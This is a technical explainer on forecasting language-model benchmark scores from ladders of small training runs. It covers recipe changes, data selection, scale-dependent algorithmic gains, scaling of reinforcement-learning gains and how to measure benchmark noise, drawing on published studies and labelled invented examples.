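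A forecaster should also repeat the test with a different prompt. With one worked example in the prompt, the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling in PaLM showed U-shaped or flat scaling instead. When written-out reasoning was added, Wei and colleagues found that Modus Tollens scores were almost perfect at every model size. If a small change of prompt reverses the trend, the forecast applies only to the prompt used to make it. If one small run doesn't fit the trend of the others, retraining it with better settings or another random seed can show whether that run is the problem.

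A forecaster can test the choice of curve by holding out the largest of the small runs. The forecaster fits an ordinary curve and one with a break to the remaining runs, then keeps whichever better predicts the held-out runs. Caballero and colleagues suggest this method for choosing the number of breaks. It can detect a turn that has already begun within the range of scales the small runs cover, but not one that begins beyond it.

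To check whether a trend reverses at larger scale, the forecaster can test released models that used about as much compute as the target will. Their recipes differ from the target's, so their scores can't replace a forecast. But if scores in several model families fall and then recover with scale on the same questions, as they did for PaLM and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a steady decline in the small runs is a poor guide to the target's score.

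## Allowing for differences between the small runs and the final training recipe

A forecast from small runs applies only to a large model with the same training recipe, and developers often change the recipe before the final run. They may use better data, alter the network, switch to a new optimizer (the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter updates) or lengthen the context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Many also finish with an annealing stage, lowering the learning rate while training on a smaller, carefully selected set of text.

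Bhagia and colleagues predicted the scores of the OLMo 2 7B and 13B models after the first stage of pretraining, before the final annealing stage. Their average error of about 4 points therefore applies to those scores and not to the finished models' scores, which also depend on annealing. None of the 16 small runs included annealing, so they provided no data on its effect. To forecast the finished models' scores, a developer would have to anneal the small runs too, on the same selected text and for a similar share of their training.

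### How a change of recipe moves the curve

Researchers measure a change in recipe by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old recipe would need to match the new one. If a model trained with 10^22 FLOP under the new recipe does as well as one trained with 2 × 10^22 FLOP under the old, the gain is 2.

When the gain is the same at every scale, the curve shifts but keeps its exponent and its floor. In the first section's invented example, a constant gain of 2 would multiply the reducible part of the loss by 2^(−0.097), or about 0.935, and lower the forecast from 2.21 to 2.18. The developer could measure such a gain at a single size and apply it to the target. When the gain varies with compute, the slope changes too, and a measurement at one size gives the wrong correction for the target.

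A new data mixture can change the level of the scaling curve for one benchmark and its slope for another. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes models whose developers removed text about a subject they didn't want the models to learn. Loss on that subject then fell with a smaller exponent as compute increased. A forecast from small runs on unfiltered data would overestimate the filtered models' performance on the subject, and the error would grow with scale. After changing the mixture, a developer using a two-step forecast also has to refit both steps.

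*Repetition.* Suppose a developer has 2 trillion tokens of good text. A small run on 100 billion tokens uses no text twice, but a target trained on 20 trillion tokens goes through all of it ten times. A model learns less from repeated text, with diminishing returns after about four passes, so a curve fitted to the small runs would be too optimistic.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied this problem by shrinking the supply of text along with the models. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample produced the worst models when compute was low, but models of 330 million parameters or more did best on it when trained for long enough. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the sample, about 14 million tokens, so models trained on its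 output soon ran out of new text.

From larger samples, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl could give better results than training on one standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP. That is some 2,000 times the compute used for Grok 4, so general web models are far from this reversal. A developer with a small specialized collection could reach one much sooner. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found a similar pattern in models trained on images with captions. Keeping only the best 10% to 20% of the data worked best at the smallest compute budget, but the 10% set quickly became less useful as compute grew and the data was repeated.

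*Optimizer.* *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW, the usual choice, after carefully tuning each one. The fastest trained models with 0.1 billion parameters about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW did, but models with 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast. A developer who measured the speedup on the smallest models and applied it to a large one would forecast too high a score.

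The gain may shrink partly because the settings are poor at larger sizes. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that rules such as μP, which adjust the settings to the model's size, are crucial for keeping the benefit. The ranking of optimizers can also change with training length. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the newer optimizer SOAP led AdamW at first on a 720-million-parameter model, but AdamW overtook it in longer training. Wen and colleagues also saw loss curves cross while the learning rate was falling, so a comparison partway through a run can favor the wrong optimizer.

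A longer context gives the model more preceding text from which to predict each token, which should lower its loss on long documents but do little for a benchmark of short questions. A longer context also adds computation that the 6ND estimate leaves out, because the network compares each token with more of the earlier ones. A developer who lengthens the context should count that extra compute and measure the loss of every run at the same context length.

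Architecture changes range from small adjustments that give a nearly constant gain at any compute budget to new designs whose gain grows with compute. These new designs can cause the largest forecasting errors.

### Choosing data with small runs

Small runs are more dependable for choosing between datasets than for predicting scores. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 1,050 models on 25 text corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination of size and corpus. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, the researchers checked whether the corpus that produced better small models also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model.

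Models with 150 million parameters predicted the correct order for about 80% of the 300 pairs, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model used about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model. Guessing would be right half the time, so the result is useful, but about 60 pairs were still in the wrong order.

Small runs ranked the corpora consistently on ARC-Easy with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but rankings on BoolQ were little better than guessing until the researchers used checkpoints from the target runs. A ranking is easier to predict when the corpora produce very different scores and retraining on the same corpus changes the score little. Even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points for some corpora.

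Measuring the probability of the correct answer, instead of accuracy, helped most on programming. On HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP, it raised the share of correct choices from near chance to about 80%. It brought no such improvement on two mathematics benchmarks.

Magnusson and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to several sizes and ranked the corpora by their forecast scores. None of the eight scaling-law versions beat ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute. Scaling laws ought to have an advantage, since a ranking at one size can't predict that one corpus will overtake another. The measured trends often crossed, but noise made it hard to tell which crossings were real.

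*DataDecide* used the same training settings for every corpus at a given model size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that a developer would tune the settings of the final run to the chosen data. They trained 125-million-parameter models on a corpus called DCLM and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. DCLM gave better results than the other version at one learning rate but worse results at a slightly higher one.

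The reason can be seen in a single training step, which lowers the validation loss by roughly aη − cη² at learning rate η. The coefficient a measures how well the training text moves the model toward predicting the validation text, and c measures the harm from overshooting. In an invented example with arbitrary units, corpus A has a = 10 and c = 2, while corpus B has a = 8 and c = 1.

| Learning rate | Improvement with A | Improvement with B |
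|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 |

Corpus A is better at the low learning rate and B at the high one. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times below normal, where the overshooting term hardly matters. They tested this on 23 datasets by comparing small models with larger ones, of up to 1 billion parameters, whose settings they had tuned for each dataset. The rank correlation between the small and large models was below 0.75 at normal learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones. Choosing data at the normal rate could raise validation loss by more than 0.25, which is about as much as the loss improved from the largest small run to the target in the first section's example.

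These experiments support the low learning rate for models that see each text once. They don't cover repeated data, where Mohri and colleagues found reversals. The choice of validation text can still affect the ranking.

Even when a forecast ranks the corpora correctly, the scores remain uncertain. In *DataDecide*, the standard two-step forecast missed the 1-billion-parameter models' scores by 3.1 points on average, and the best version missed by 2.6. These forecasts used every smaller size, so the 1-billion-parameter models had only about 2.3 times the compute of the largest small run. A developer can ignore errors of this size when choosing between corpora that differ by 10 points, but not when trying to determine whether a model will reach 70%.

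The low learning rate that improves rankings also makes the small runs less useful for forecasting scores. A model trained at a hundredth of the normal learning rate learns far less than usual, so its loss doesn't belong on the target's scaling curve.

### Methods that help more at larger scale

A scale-dependent method has a compute-equivalent gain that changes with the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. In the example, the gain is 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

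A forecaster who measured the gain at 10^20 FLOP and assumed it was constant would multiply the target's compute by 1.1 instead of 4. This would underestimate the target's effective compute (the compute the old recipe would need for the same result) by a factor of about 3.6. Under the law that Ruan and colleagues fitted to GSM8K, 3.6 times as much compute raises a forecast of 50% to 76%.

The forecaster could avoid much of this error by measuring the gain at several sizes. If the gain rises by the same factor, about 1.3, with each tenfold increase in compute, small runs will show the trend.

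| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the old recipe |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.1 |
| 10^21 | 1.4 |
| 10^22 | 1.8 |
| 10^25 (target) | 4.0 |

Small runs cannot reveal the gain if it begins only beyond their range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case, in which better algorithms bring no further benefit until a developer has enough training compute to use them.

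*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence that the gain from some methods depends on scale. It compares the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The Transformer's gain was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017, when the Transformer was new, gives a gain of about 77.

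Most later improvements behaved differently. When the researchers replaced four components of a modern Transformer with older versions, the curves for the two models had almost the same exponent. A forecaster could treat changes like these as a simple shift of the curve.

Small gains don't simply multiply when changes are combined. At small scale, the combined changes from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separately measured gains predicts a 21.7-fold gain. A developer who tests each improvement alone and multiplies the results may therefore overestimate the gain from the final recipe.

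Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the gain from dividing compute between model size and data according to the Chinchilla findings instead of Kaplan's. The two rules perform similarly at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but their performance diverges at larger ones. In the reconstruction of progress up to 2023, total efficiency relative to an LSTM improved 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers accounted for a factor of 352 and the new division of compute for a factor of 3.7, leaving only about 2.6 for everything else.

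Those totals are much less certain than the direction of the trend, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the results for larger models are extrapolated. An earlier statistical analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that changes in scaling exponents had contributed very little. But it relied on published models, and training budgets grew over the same years in which new methods appeared. Their effects are hard to separate in such data, so controlled experiments are better evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the progress, but Gundlach's team left data quality out of its totals because the estimates were too uncertain.

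Estimates of the gain from a single method can differ widely, as they do for mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues took a constant gain of 2 from earlier work. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other papers, one with a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and one with a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. In both papers, the gain grows with compute, so a forecaster can assume that it probably rises, but should measure its size on the actual recipe.

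Davidson asks whether AI systems that automate AI research could improve very quickly without more computing hardware. If past progress depended on growing training budgets, estimates based on it would be too high. Davidson argues that the bias is probably small, because companies are likely to measure progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time.

Davidson guesses that a company works out how much compute its previous algorithms would have needed to match its newest model. Suppose the company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, the measured gain is about 3.3. To remove the effect of extra compute, the company could use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the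 gain at fixed compute is 2.5.

All these numbers are invented. Companies have not published the measurements that would settle the question, though Davidson asks them to. Even if the argument is right, it is of little help to someone forecasting from a ladder of small runs, who has to extrapolate over a much larger increase in compute at once. In the mixture-of-experts example, the gain grows by only 13% when compute triples, but it more than doubles when compute grows 1,000-fold.

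### Correcting the forecast after a change

The most direct remedy is to retrain the ladder of small models with the new recipe. The OLMo 2 ladder used 3.2% as much compute as the 7B target, so repeating it once is practical, but repeating it after each of five changes would take 16%. Settling on a set of changes and testing them together takes less compute and avoids multiplying gains that overlap. The new runs should include annealing and repeat their data about as often as the target will.

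A single run of intermediate size can test whether the gain is still growing. The 13B OLMo 2 target used about 200 times the compute of the largest small run. A run with 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, 7% of the target's compute, would divide that gap into two steps of about 14 times each. The developer should forecast this run's loss before training it. If the loss is lower than forecast by more than the usual variation between runs, the new recipe probably helps more at larger scale, and the developer can refit the curve to include the new point.

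When a change comes too late for either test, the developer has to widen the forecast's interval. If the gain from a new architecture could be between 1.1 and 4 at the target's scale, a GSM8K forecast of 50% becomes a range of 50% to 76%, before adding the curve's uncertainty. If a new optimizer's gain was shrinking across the small runs, the range should extend downward instead.

The developer can make a more precise check by recording separate forecasts for the model before and after annealing, then testing it at both points. Comparing the first score with its forecast gives the error of the ladder, and comparing the change in score with the forecast change gives the error in the assumed benefit of annealing.

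## Forecasting the gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining

Forecasting the pretrained model's performance used to be almost enough to predict what the released model could do, as it was for GPT-4's exam results. Developers of reasoning models now add two things pretraining loss doesn't measure. They use reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and they let the finished model write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

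DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on reinforcement learning (RL) for its model R1-Zero, equivalent to 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. The gains from RL can also depend on the details of the training. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised the expected plateau in its pass rate from 52% to 61%. The pretrained model was the same in both cases, so a forecast of its loss could not have predicted the difference.

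In a typical setup, the model writes 16 answers to each problem and a program marks them. The training software then makes the answers that beat the average for that problem more probable. If all 16 are wrong, none beats the average, so none is reinforced. A model with a pass rate of 10% has an 81% chance of getting at least one of the 16 right, but a model with a pass rate of 0.1% has only a 1.6% chance. The gain from RL therefore depends partly on which problems the pretrained model can already solve occasionally.

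### Predicting the rest of a run

Khatri and colleagues fitted the pass rate R to the RL compute C with a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B is the efficiency term, and a larger B makes the curve steeper.

Other researchers use a straight line, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. In the invented example below, both formulas fit the three measurements exactly. R₀ is 20%, and the sigmoid has A = 60%, C_mid = 4,000 and B = 1.

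| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (measured) | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4,000 (measured) | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 (measured) | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 16,000 (forecast) | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| 64,000 (forecast) | 57.6% | 66.7% |

The forecasts differ by about 1 point after one doubling and by 9 points after three. The ceiling is even harder to estimate. If the third measurement were 47.7% instead of 46.7%, the sigmoid's ceiling would rise from 60% to 73%, but its forecast for 16,000 GPU-hours only from 52% to 55%.

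Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems and had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because including the earliest part of a run made the results less stable. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to measurements up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, they used measurements up to 16,000 GPU-hours to predict performance at 45,000.

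In both cases, the later measurements lay close to the predicted curve. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings that varied by about 2 percentage points either way, so a forecast of the ceiling is uncertain by at least that much. The two extrapolations cover only 2 to 3 times the compute used for fitting, and quite different formulas can give similar predictions over that range. They are good evidence that a stable run continues smoothly, but weaker evidence that the fitted ceiling is correct.

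The fits also helped to compare recipes whose early results were misleading. Allowing the model 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling, and extrapolating the curve correctly predicted that the model with the longer limit would eventually score higher. Larger batches showed the same pattern. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising, so a forecast that is accurate for problems similar to the training problems may not be accurate for a benchmark.

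Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested such forecasts on outside benchmarks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and separately on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps and then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After step 200, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run leveled off as the sigmoid predicted. A fairly small change in the training problems thus changed which formula forecast better, and this could not be seen from the early fit. Forecasts for mathematics benchmarks were reliable, but those for coding and planning were much less so.

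The Tea Leaves benchmark of Zhao and colleagues covers a far wider range of runs. Of its 682 runs, 150 are RL runs from more than 20 code repositories, and the forecaster again sees only the first 20% of each. Its skill score is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast)/(error of repeating the last value)

Suppose the loss is 3.00 after 20% of a run and is 0.30 lower, on average, at the later points. Predicting 3.00 for every later point gives an average error of 0.30. A forecast with an average error of 0.10 has a skill of 1 − 0.10/0.30, or 0.67, and one that does worse than repeating 3.00 has a negative skill. To combine many runs, Zhao and colleagues take the geometric mean of these error ratios and subtract it from 1.

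The best language models' skill was 0.66 on loss curves but 0.43 on reward curves, which track how well the answers of the model being trained score during RL. A lower skill doesn't necessarily mean a larger error, because rewards often fluctuate around a level that changes slowly, so a forecast that repeats the last value is hard to beat. Claude Opus 5, the best forecaster of rewards, relied partly on the description and code of the experiment, and its skill fell to 0.33 without them. Forecasting loss well also didn't guarantee forecasting rewards well, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.65 on the loss curves of fine-tuning runs but −0.15 on rewards.

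Warnings of failing runs were unreliable even shortly before the failure. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 runs that failed with 200 similar healthy ones. The best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time when the failure was 2% of the run's planned budget away (guessing would give 50%). This rate fell to between 61% and 67% when the failure was 10% of the budget away. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of the failures.

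Khatri and colleagues had an easier problem because they saw a third to a half of each run, used a recipe chosen for its stability, and averaged 16,000 answers for every measurement. A developer who wants predictable RL curves can copy at least the averaging by testing the model regularly on a large, fixed set of held-out problems.

### Predicting the result from the pretrained model

Forecasting the rest of a run is easier than forecasting a planned one because the starting model, the training problems and the recipe stay the same. The forecaster has measured R₀ and can estimate the other three constants from the run so far. For a model that doesn't exist yet, all four constants are unknown, and they depend on the model. With the same recipe, Scout had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of its RL compute. Khatri and colleagues present their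 law as valid for a fixed model and fixed training data, and leave laws that cover model size and pretraining compute to later work. *How to scale RL*, a commentary on the paper from Interconnects, also describes these fits as very far from the scaling laws of pretraining.

*Pretraining loss.* Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, come closest to testing the whole sequence, using chess instead of ordinary language. They pretrained small language models on records of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the researchers derived the law

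R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C/C_ref).

L is the pretraining loss, N the model size, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the RL compute. The function f gives the pass rate at a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, and g gives the gain in pass rate from each tenfold increase in RL compute. At the reference compute, models with lower pretraining loss had higher pass rates after RL, with a rank correlation of −0.99 between loss and pass rate. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens added roughly 1.7 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

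Loss explained about 98% of the variation in pass rate after RL at the reference compute, compared with only 70% before RL. This is encouraging for forecasters, since RL could have changed the models' ranking unpredictably.

Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted its pass rates. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the model's measured pretraining loss, and 1.9 points when they predicted the loss from model size and data, as a developer would have to do before pretraining. When they left out every run of the largest size in the RL experiments, 680 million parameters, the error grew to 4.8 points, even though that size was only 3.4 times the next largest. The pretraining runs available for predicting the loss went up to 1 billion parameters, so even this test was easier than a real forecast.

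Shen and colleagues found a similar relation between loss and results after RL in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text. Their 14 checkpoints came from one run, so the experiment tests the effect of more data but not of a larger model. In both experiments, the pretraining text was close to the final task. Loss on general web text would probably predict results less precisely, as it did for some benchmarks in the OLMo 2 forecasts.

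A second candidate is the pretrained model's pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, because RL needs some correct answers to reinforce. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares RL runs started from successive pretraining checkpoints. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally also had a higher pass@k afterward.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested forecasts made at a later stage, after the fine-tuning on worked solutions that usually precedes RL. They varied the fine-tuning of two models, applied the same RL afterwards, and measured the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks. They then fitted a straight line to half of the resulting models and used it to predict the final scores of the rest. The table shows R², the share of the variation in final scores that each measurement predicted.

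| Model | What varied in fine-tuning | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Loss on held-out solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Number of examples and repetitions | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Number of examples and repetitions | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | Choice of examples | 0.58 | 0.92 | Not comparable |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Choice of examples | 0.73 | 0.98 | Not comparable |

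The ordinary score before RL was the weakest predictor in every row of the table. For example, Mistral's score before RL kept rising through four passes over the same examples, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. Calibrating the better predictors still required putting half of the models through RL before predicting the results of the other half. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of the comparison because its final scores were nearly the same whichever fine-tuning they used.

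A low pass@k before RL is a warning that RL may have few successes to reinforce, but it isn't a reliable upper bound on performance after RL. It would be a hard limit if RL only helped a model solve on the first try problems it could already solve in many tries. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) discusses the evidence for this view, mainly that pretrained models often catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts, but treats pass@k as an imperfect measure of a model's reasoning ability. Cheng and colleagues found that RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1,024 on most mathematics tests. On BoxNet, which the pretrained Qwen3 model rarely solved, RL raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%.

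*Smaller models.* Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used RL results from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to predict how quickly the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Their law describes the share of wrong answers, W:

log W = −k(N) log C + E(N), with k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

The learning rate k grows with model size but levels off. With the constants fitted to the smaller base models (K = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion), ten times as much RL compute should cut wrong answers by about 20% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 25% for the largest. If the largest model got 60% of the problems wrong before this increase in compute, it should get about 45% wrong afterward. The prediction closely matched the measured slope.

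However, the law predicts only the slope. E(N) is a separate constant for each model, so a forecaster has to measure the large model's starting level. Tan and colleagues could do this because the Qwen team had already pretrained the model. The gains were also mostly limited to mathematics. Scores on programming and science questions hardly changed, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

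Small models may be more dependable for choosing an RL algorithm. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) reports that VAPO beat another algorithm, DAPO, on competition mathematics by 60% to 50% with a 32-billion-parameter model and by 79% to 73% with a 150-billion-parameter one. The order stayed the same, although the lead shrank from 10 points to 6. An advantage gained before RL may also last. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with an extra stage of training began RL 2 points ahead on a software benchmark and was still 2.6 points ahead after 20 steps. The run was too short to show whether the extra training increased the gain from RL.

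### The untested link

No one has publicly used small models that went through both pretraining and RL to predict how a much larger general-purpose language model would score after RL, before that larger model was pretrained. The separate parts of such a forecast have some support. Series of small runs at increasing sizes predict the pretraining loss of larger runs, early RL results predict later ones, and measurements on a finished pretrained model help predict its score after RL. The chess experiments combine these parts, but only for chess and for models with fewer than a billion parameters.

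The chess experiment would be difficult to repeat with general language models because small ones rarely solve the problems that developers use for RL. A ladder of smaller models would need easier problems, and the forecaster would then have to show that progress on those predicts progress on the hard ones. Until someone does this, a developer can forecast the pretrained model's score with a known error but can give only a wide range for the gain from RL. Once pretraining is under way, the developer can narrow that range by applying a short stretch of RL to successive checkpoints of the target model and measuring how the gain changes.

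## Measuring benchmark noise and testing a forecasting method on past models

A forecast of 70% can be good even if the model then scores 67%. The model might have scored 70% on a different set of similar questions, on a second attempt at the same ones, with a different prompt layout, or after retraining with another random seed. A forecaster has to measure these effects to know how much of the error comes from the forecasting method.

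### How the number of questions limits precision

Suppose a model can correctly answer a share p of all possible questions of some kind, and a benchmark contains n of them, chosen independently. The standard error is the typical distance between the benchmark score and p:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of the time, the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. Nobody knows p itself, so researchers put the measured score in its place. For GPT-4, this gives:

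| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Standard error (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 67.0% | 3.7 | 59.8% to 74.2% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 86.4% | 0.3 | 85.8% to 87.0% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 970 questions to detect a true 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time.

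The formula gives too small an error when questions come in groups. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so those questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller corrects for this with

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such ordered pairs. If scores within a group are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. If they tend to be high or low together, it is positive and the error grows.

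| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (math in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |

By this measure, DROP's 9,622 questions are worth only about 1,000 independent ones.

### Randomness in the answers

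Most models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The standard error above already includes this. Miller separates it from the luck of which questions are in the benchmark, using an example in which the model's success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One third of the variance (the square of the standard error) then comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from the sampling of answers. With 164 questions, the total standard error of 3.9 points consists of 2.3 points from the questions and 3.2 from the answers. (The squares add up, not the errors themselves.)

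Averaging several answers per question reduces only the second part. In this example, four answers per question halve the total variance, and even unlimited answers would remove only two thirds of it. Miller advises against reducing this part by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always gets right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, so its answers no longer vary, but scores differ more between questions. Wang (2025) observed this on the CRUXEval benchmark in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Sampling caused most of the noise at a temperature of 0.8 and the choice of questions caused most of it at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

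Which part of the noise matters depends on the forecast. If the small runs and the target model all answer the same 164 problems, and the forecast is of the score on exactly those problems, only the sampling noise counts, because the choice of problems is fixed. A forecast of how well the model will write short programs in general has to account for both parts. Wang found that when comparing two models, sampling usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so extra answers to each question are often worth sampling.

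### Random seeds and neighboring checkpoints

Training is random too. The seed determines the model's initial parameters and often the order of its training data. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial parameters, each on 210 billion tokens. The table compares the standard deviation of the models' final scores with the standard error that the formula gives for the average score.

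| Benchmark | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU (text of each option) | 37.5% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| MMLU (option letters) | 25.9% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| HumanEval | 11.9% | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The seed had little effect on scores on the large benchmarks, except on MMLU with letter answers, where the models still scored near chance. Scores can vary more between seeds for smaller models. *Physics of Language Models* reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data order fixed, although HellaSwag scores were again fairly stable.

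Seeds also affect the loss, and therefore the first step of a two-step forecast. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across seeds. Changing only the initial parameters or only the data order produced nearly as much variation as changing both. In the first section's example, an error of 0.01 in the largest of the small runs moved the forecast by 0.04, so seed noise of this size would move it by about 0.03.

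Retraining a large model ten times to measure benchmark noise is too expensive for most developers. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the variation between the last checkpoints of a single run could be used instead. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders. They then compared the variation between the finished models with the variation between one run's last checkpoints. Across benchmarks, checkpoint variation accounted for 82% of the differences in noise from initial parameters and 86% of the differences in noise from data order. A developer can therefore use the checkpoints of one run to estimate which benchmarks are sensitive to initial parameters and data order, without training more models.

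Neither method measures how much a score depends on which questions happen to be in the benchmark. Wang points out that every seed and checkpoint is evaluated on the same questions, so a very smooth training curve on 100 questions can still give a poor estimate of the model's general ability.

### Checkpoint noise and forecast error

Heineman and colleagues define noise as the standard deviation of a model's last few checkpoint scores divided by their average. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the group's average score. If 25 small models score between 40% and 50% with an average of 45%, the signal is 0.22. If one model's last few checkpoints average 45% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the noise is 0.02 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 11.

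They measured signal and noise on 30 benchmarks, using the *DataDecide* models, the OLMo 2 ladder and many other open models. The ratio of signal to noise predicted well whether small models would rank training datasets in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did (a correlation of 0.79). Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well.

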